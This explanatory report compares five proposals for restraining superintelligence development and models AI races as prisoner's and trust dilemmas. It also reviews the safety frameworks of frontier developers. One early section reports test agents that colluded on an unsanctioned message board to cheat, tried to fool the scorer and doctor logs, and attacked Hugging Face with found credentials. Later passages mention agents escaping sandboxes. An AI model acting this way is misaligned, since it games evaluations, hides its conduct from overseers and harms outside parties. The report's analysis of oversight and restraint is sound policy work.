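# Five Ways to Restrain the Development of Superintelligence, Compared on Effectiveness and Feasibility

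## The five options and the two scales

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. It does not exist yet, but several companies are working towards it. Governments, AI companies and campaigners have proposed ways to slow or stop that work because they doubt that anyone could control the result. Their main proposals fall into five groups: self-governance by companies, domestic regulation, transparency coordination, conditional pauses and full pauses. These differ in how much they would achieve and how likely anyone is to adopt them.

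### How developers build frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Training means running enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting it until its outputs improve. Compute is the computing power this takes. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question, and it also takes compute. A government could forbid new training but still allow inference, so customers could keep using the models they already have.

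Recursive self-improvement makes that distinction less clear. The term covers any use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI still. It ranges from a researcher having a model write some code to models choosing the experiments, running them and training their successors with no human involved. An AI system doing research is performing inference, so a company that had stopped training could still use its finished models to design the next one.

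METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has taken the closest look so far at how much AI already speeds up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

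The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is even more tentative. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

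Even so, doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' effective labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. If better methods had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two count equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so effective labour must have grown between four and nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which brings Cotra's guess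 to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and each step depends on an assumption that nobody outside the company can test.

### Why restraint became a live question in 2026

The speed of AI development would alarm fewer people if developers could reliably control what they build. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, gave strong reason to doubt that they can. About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent determined it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unsanctioned message board on 8 July. Within hours more than 50 agents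 had posted there and found a general way to cheat. Their written reasoning shows that they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail them for cheating, so they spent days working on ways to trick it and doctor the logs. This led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found login credentials for the site and later designed a malicious upload that made its server hand over unrelated files. Some 700 agents joined in, most often saying that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The test required agents to exploit flaws in the programs it assigned them, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on a single week of activity, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards from the investigation.

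Two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early count on the letter's own page was 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Willison (2026) gives 1,324 in a post of 2 August. The signers warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Their one request is for the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. Some coverage went further than the signers did, including the headline of ABC11's *Employees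 at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, is closer to the text, describing tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers the signers' restraint deliberate, since people who would not sign a call to intervene now may still support groundwork for a later intervention. The signers therefore endorse none of the five options, though several of the options would need the tools they request.

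### The five options

Self-governance means limits that companies set for themselves, alone or together, without being legally required to. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee.

Domestic regulation means binding rules that one country, state or bloc imposes on developers under its jurisdiction. A simple example would be a law requiring a licence for any training run above a set amount of compute.

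Under transparency coordination, companies or states agree to share information about capabilities, incidents or computing power, but they don't commit to slowing down. For example, two governments might promise to warn each other within a day whenever an AI system breaks out of a test environment.

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop development if a stated condition is met, such as the appearance of a dangerous capability or the lack of a safeguard. For example, frontier developers might agree to halt training once any of their models can run a research project from start to finish without human help.

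A full pause halts all development towards superintelligence without waiting for a trigger. An example would be a treaty that ended frontier training worldwide on a fixed date, regardless of what models could do by then.

The differences come down to who acts, what must stop and what starts the restraint.

| Option | Who acts | What must stop | What starts the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance | One company, or several together | Whatever the companies choose | The companies' own decision |
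| Domestic regulation | A legislature or regulator | Whatever the law forbids within its reach | The law's entry into force |
| Transparency coordination | Companies or states that reach an agreement | Nothing | The agreement starts the sharing of information; no restraint follows automatically |
| Conditional pause | Companies or states, alone or together | The development that the commitment names | The stated condition |
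| Full pause | Every state that hosts frontier development, if the halt is to be complete | All development towards superintelligence | A date or a decision, with no trigger |

Real proposals often fit more than one row of the table. A company that promises to stop training at a certain danger level has adopted a conditional pause through self-governance. Its promise has the problems of both options, since the company can withdraw it and somebody has to decide whether the condition holds. Writing the same commitment into law would reduce the first problem but not the second. Pacing also fits several rows, since a company policy, a statute or a treaty could require a waiting period between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one.

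A threshold also becomes a conditional pause only if the developer commits to stop work on reaching it. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra quotes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. This definition specifies when to raise concern, but does not by itself commit the company to stop work.

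### Effectiveness and feasibility

Effectiveness is how much an option, if adopted as designed, would lower the chance that anyone builds superintelligence before it can be done safely. Because this covers every developer, even a strict rule may do very little if it restrains only the most careful one. Delay counts only to the extent that it makes a safe outcome more likely, so an option gets little credit for a year in which nobody learns to control AI any better.

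Feasibility is how likely an option is to be adopted and administered successfully. Political feasibility concerns the people who must agree to the option: a company's board, a parliamentary majority, or the governments of rival powers. Administrative feasibility concerns the people who must run the scheme and check that everyone complies. A country that never signs a treaty makes the treaty less effective, because the treaty does not cover it. If inspectors cannot find hidden computers in a country that did sign, the failure is administrative.

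An option can do well on one kind of feasibility and badly on the other. A pause that starts when AI doubles the pace of progress may be fairly easy to win support for, since it restricts nothing today, but it would be harder to run because the speedup is hard to measure. METR's team had eleven weeks and unusual access to internal data, and its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. An official with the same evidence could defend either starting the pause or waiting. Milder thresholds raise similar doubts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

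Because the effectiveness score assumes that an option is adopted, the option that scores highest may not be the best one to pursue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full pause would remove 80% of the danger and has a 5% chance of adoption, while a licensing law would remove 20% and has a 50% chance. Multiplying the two figures gives an expected reduction of 4% for the pause and 10% for the law. Different guesses could reverse the order. This calculation also ignores how the options affect each other's chances. A campaign for a full pause might help a licensing law pass by making it look moderate. A weak law might also persuade legislators that they had already dealt with the problem. And an option that only some parties adopt can do worse than its score suggests, if the careful developers stop and the careless ones catch up. That risk is one form of the incentive to race. Axios' *AI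 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) sums up this incentive by saying that no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

The five options are usually placed along a diagonal, with self-governance at the easy and weak end, a full pause at the hard and strong end, and domestic regulation, transparency coordination and conditional pauses in between. This pattern is reasonable to expect because binding restraint costs developers money and deprives states of a possible advantage, so stronger restraint should meet more opposition.

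That reasoning applies mainly to politics. Stricter rules are not necessarily harder to administer. Inspectors may find it simpler to enforce a flat ban on large training runs than to judge whether a model has crossed a contested threshold. The middle of the diagonal also looks doubtful from the definitions alone. Transparency coordination does not require anyone to stop anything, so any effect it has must come from what companies and governments do with the information. Domestic regulation covers everything from a duty to publish a document to an outright ban, so a single position for it can only be an average.

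No one can measure where the options fall on these scales, because no government has ever run a full pause on superintelligence and there are no past cases from which to calculate how much a treaty would lower the danger. A rating of low, medium or high is therefore a judgement, and is only as good as the reasons given for it. New events can also change a rating quickly. A year before *Pacing the Frontier*, few people would have predicted that the chief executive of one frontier developer and the chief scientist of another would sign the same request for tools to slow their own industry.

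## Why companies and states keep racing

A developer that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and staff to its rivals, who share any resulting gain in safety without giving up anything themselves. States face the same incentive to keep racing, with military power at stake as well as money. Each of the five options has to overcome this incentive.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment, made in earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It cited "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Pausing alone could therefore, in its view, leave the world less safe. The argument is convenient for a company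 that wants to continue, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen.

Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Governments show less interest in slowing down. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this as part of a wider American belief that a race with China is already under way. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), governments that hold this belief endorse responsible AI in principle, then postpone or weaken concrete limits because they fear losing the lead.

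### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People usually call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Each cell in this example shows a state's own payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are invented.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
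|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival pauses, a state gets 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each if both had paused. Promises don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise to pause gains by breaking its own.

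A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, differs in one respect: racing alone is worse than pausing together. The payoffs below come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. (Their own table prints the second player's payoff first. Anyone who reads it the usual way will find a game in which pausing always pays.)

| Trust dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
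| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each state wants to do whatever the other does. If both pause or both race, the outcome is stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone.

Whether an agreement can last depends on which dilemma the states face. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to keep punishing cheating or rewarding compliance heavily enough to cancel the gain from racing. In the trust dilemma, neither state wants to cheat if the other complies, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will comply. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks its rival has a better than one in nine chance of pausing.

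Public statements rarely show which game the players are in. Transformer takes the Davos remarks as an admission of a prisoner's dilemma, but Hassabis's answer fits both payoff tables, since in each the players do better if they all pause than if they all race. Knowing whether DeepMind would carry on if all its rivals had already stopped would better distinguish the two games.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a trust dilemma. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value. In the paper's model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and acceleration by either one imposes a risk on both. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that accelerating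 alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The expected gain from accelerating is then 30% of the difference between 10 and 2, or 2.4. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected harm from the shared risk is less than 2.4, and in a trust dilemma if it is more.

Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far off, because each country can punish a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, and the punishment has time to take effect. This works only if each country can detect what the other is doing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accounting for risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation.

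### Four outcomes in one model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a halt on superintelligence. (Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.) In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses puts safety first and creates no risk of catastrophe. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, which would ruin both states.

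Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap is the leading state's advantage over the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1. At C = 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
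- Technological uncertainty, σ, sets how loosely capability predicts the winner. When it is close to zero, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

The formula for a state's expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the state's chance of keeping control if it wins, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and r is the corresponding chance for its rival. The first half covers a win by the state, which gets 1 if it keeps control and loses C if it doesn't. The second half covers a win by the rival. If the rival keeps control, the state gets whatever the rival has not taken. If the rival loses control, the state loses C.

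Take two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.50. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). At C = 1 that comes to 0.57, so racing pays. At C = 3 it comes to 0.33, so pausing pays. The formula gives these payoffs for all four combinations:

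| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| C = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race because each fears that the other will get there first. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. For equal states, it occurs at every value of C below about 1.6.

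The middle row, where the outcome is called Trust, is a trust dilemma and covers values from 1.6 to about 8.9. The bottom row, Safe Harmony, covers higher values, where catastrophe would be so damaging that a state should pause even if its rival races.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, needs a clear leader. If C stays at 3 but one state has enough of a lead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader should pause whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Even with the risk of catastrophe, that lifts its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.15, so it races.

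C matters most, but the other quantities can also change the outcome. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, Preemption between equal states ends at C = 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because racing gives less of an advantage when luck matters more. If racing carried a 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, Preemption would continue until C reached 2.9.

That sensitivity is a problem because the 15% has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of disasters such as human extinction at 10% or more. The figure should measure how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, but the survey answers concern advanced AI in general.

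### Would a state that raced alone be better off?

Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma without estimating probabilities. They start from the beliefs of racing advocates that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue that these beliefs make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

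The first risk is war. A technology that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival's deterrent would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival might attack data centres before the technology was finished. Secrecy wouldn't solve this problem, because if spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. The second risk is loss of control. A decisive advantage implies a very fast leap in capability, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that can overpower any army can also overpower its owner's. The third risk is that whoever controlled such a system at home could escape every democratic check. A state that raced alone would have to survive all three, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that it would prefer mutual restraint.

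This is a good answer to people who hold those beliefs. It is weaker against a government that expects superintelligence to bring a large but not decisive advantage, because that government would also expect smaller dangers. The conclusion also depends on an assumed payoff of 2 for racing alone. Even in a trust dilemma, fear can start a race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will build superintelligence.

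Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defends the opposing view, that accelerating is plausibly the better choice whatever rivals do. Whoever accelerates gains a decisive lead if rivals hold back, and whoever fails to keep up risks becoming irrelevant if rivals accelerate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues loses security. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so it cannot show that racing remains worthwhile once states count that risk. Dasdan is more careful, and accepts that accelerating is always the better choice only if the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper argues is likely but does not prove.

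The claim that a pause would hand victory to China is a strong argument against the United States pausing alone. Roussel and colleagues quote a version from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to a $53 billion investment programme by the Chinese company Alibaba. But pausing alone is the worst result for a state in both games, so the argument leaves open what China would do if the United States stopped and could prove it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American officials may start a race by assuming that China is already committed to one.

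Both sides therefore accept much the same logic but disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is and how much winning is worth. On those questions, the trust dilemma view is more convincing for anyone who takes extinction seriously, but the evidence that governments do is weaker.

### What the models leave out

A state acts on the risk it perceives, which may differ from the true risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, polls showing public concern, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. None of this shows that any government now perceives enough risk to pause.

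In the model, both states also estimate the same cost, C. Suppose instead that one of two equal states estimates C at 3 and the other at 1. The second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too. One sceptical government is enough to prevent an agreement, so persuading only the more cautious side achieves little.

States also contain competing players. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president plays a second game against domestic opponents, over a four-year term. Company executives have personal stakes too. One commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may see getting it soon as a matter of life and death. The race also has more than two developers, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to narrow the range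 of conditions in which a pause makes sense.

A lasting ban is harder to justify by self-interest than a delay that leads to safe superintelligence. In the Roussel model, somebody still wins safely after a mutual pause, so the pause is worth 0.50 to each of two equal states. The LessWrong post instead assumes that a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, and values that outcome at zero. Racing alone is then worse than pausing only if the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k), where doom is k times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. At the Roussel model's 15% risk, doom would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good for pausing to be better, compared with 1.6 times in that model.

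The model's choice between racing and pausing also leaves out most of what governments are considering. It doesn't include the option of continuing under tighter safety rules, though Roussel and colleagues suspect that this would be the best choice in some narrow range of conditions. Domestic regulation and transparency coordination mostly fall between racing and pausing, so the model applies to them only through the quantities they might change, such as how much risk a racing state runs or how much it knows about its rival.

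### What each outcome implies for the five options

In Safe Harmony, each state would pause out of self-interest. Domestic regulation could then achieve most of what a treaty would, since a government that wanted to stop could require its own companies to stop. It would still need to regulate them, because a company may give less weight to catastrophe than its government does.

In Subversion, restraint by the leader helps even if nobody follows. With the lead in the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% when both states race to about 6% when only the laggard does. Self-governance could achieve this if the leader were a company. Anthropic has promised that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. A conditional or full pause that covers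 both sides has to offer the laggard something. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the laggard in that example does better by pausing, so a promise to share the benefits could work better than a threat.

In Trust, both conditional and full pauses can last, and transparency coordination is most useful because it gives each side the confidence it needs that the other will pause. For equal states in the Roussel model, when C is 2, each must believe the other is at least 79% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48% when C is 3 and 13% when C is 6. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification need not be perfect, but it has to be good when the parties are only mildly afraid. Verification may also get harder over time because computing power is growing, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues.

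Preemption is the hardest case. Self-governance achieves little, since a pause by one of two equal players lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. Domestic regulation can end the race between companies under one government, because a regulator can punish companies that cheat, but the race between states continues. Sharing information may even make matters worse, since knowing a rival's progress can increase the danger in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A full pause would need penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. A conditional pause would need them too, unless the event that triggers it also convinces both governments that the harm from catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of victory.

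## Self-governance by AI companies

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance the precautions they will take depending on what a model can do. Each company writes and applies its own framework, and can rewrite it. Some companies have also slowed down when no framework required it, and in September 2026 several of their leaders said publicly that they favoured slowing down together.

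### How a safety framework works

Suppose a developer worries that its models could help someone make a biological weapon. A typical framework deals with this in five steps:

1. The company defines a capability threshold, for example that a model gives substantial help to someone with only basic scientific training.
2. Its staff test each new model to see whether it has reached the threshold or come close.
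3. If it has, the framework specifies safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model.
4. The chief executive or a senior committee decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training.
5. A board or another body may have the power to overrule that decision.

A framework works as a conditional pause only if the fourth step can end in a decision to stop. Much also depends on the fifth step, because the people deciding usually want to release the model.

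Anthropic's founders largely have the last word at the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. The founders hold a special class of share that lets them run the company more or less indefinitely. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board. The trust takes control only once enough founders have left, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This arrangement would protect the founders' decisions from impatient shareholders, whether those decisions were cautious or reckless.

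### Anthropic's record

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if no competitor is close behind, but that is also when it has the least to lose by delaying.

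The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research had its first real use in November. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it says does not seem close. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects the AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress that Cotra quotes, and the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

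Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that these two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

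Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because test scores show how fast research was going some time ago, and a company that waits for them will decide late. The evidence was also already close to the threshold. METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check unpublished forecasts. Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration the company expects from them or when, and the company kept its forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

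Meeting the threshold did not stop any work. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and further risk reports with external review. These precautions are useful, but they make fast research safer without slowing it down. Anthropic also has a strong reason not to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement, which the safety policy treats as a warning, is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. The company has also committed to spending about $800 billion on compute.

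### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In AI research, one way to reach Critical is for a generation of improvement to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. This threshold is much higher than Anthropic's doubling, but the consequence is more severe, since OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

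Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels." In the September 2025 version, one level covers models that substantially accelerate AI progress. When a model reaches a level, the company tightens security and reviews a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is below a stated level. For models that could automate AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale use inside Google. The company revises its framework, so these details may have changed.

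With Anthropic's change of February 2026, all three developers had made some of their restraint depend on their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Such conditions are understandable for each company, but they are likely to make the frameworks weakest when competition is closest.

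### How much time Anthropic's voluntary delays buy

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was going beyond its policy in two ways. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data.) It would also try a 14-day waiting period before using each new model in its AI research.

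The six-week delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

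*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its training run postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but the effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them once training starts.

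The 14-day waiting period is more effective, if Anthropic keeps it up for as long as AI is rapidly accelerating its own development. This is because the rule would apply to one model after another and slow the feedback from each to the next. Lifland's median estimate is that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. But Anthropic has so far adopted the rule only as an experiment, and a delay at one company postpones a milestone for the world only if that company would have reached it first.

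| Voluntary step | What has to wait | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, once | Pretraining of one model | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, throughout | Use of each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |

If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal and better behaved, the world will be a little safer even if superintelligence is delayed by only days. Outsiders have trouble telling whether it will. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers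 from capabilities to safety work.

OpenAI has also stopped training, though after failures. In late September it was pausing for a second time because its agents had again escaped a sandbox, according to a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A company will evidently pause when its own systems escape its control, which is easier to justify to investors than pausing because of what a future model might do.

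### The race to the top

A delay of a few days would matter more if other companies copied it. Amodei has long argued that companies do copy good practice, in what he calls a race to the top. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company shows a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff and customers then pushes the others to adopt it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

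The main evidence for this is Amodei's own account, but some of his critics accept part of it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also likes the effect overall, but suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits.

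A more serious problem is that the method works best for the company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei concedes this. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and that this is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. The method also seems to suit some practices better than others. A company that publishes its safety research may attract better staff, and a rival can do the same with little sacrifice, whereas copying a six-week delay sets the rival back six weeks.

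In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that companies should not set the pace at all. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". (Two months later Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.) In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf argues that outside monitoring fails for a similar reason unless a government backs it. The law requires banks to have supervisors on their premises, whereas Karpf expects voluntary monitors to end up depending on the companies they watch.

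Anthropic's February policy change supports Karpf's point about revision. His suggestion that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is less fair. In the November essay, published after Karpf's article, Amodei calls for mandatory testing and for laws that would block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. He treats voluntary steps as a first step toward legislation. He and Karpf still disagree about how much say a leading company should have over the rules that will bind it and its competitors.

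### Whether one company should stop alone

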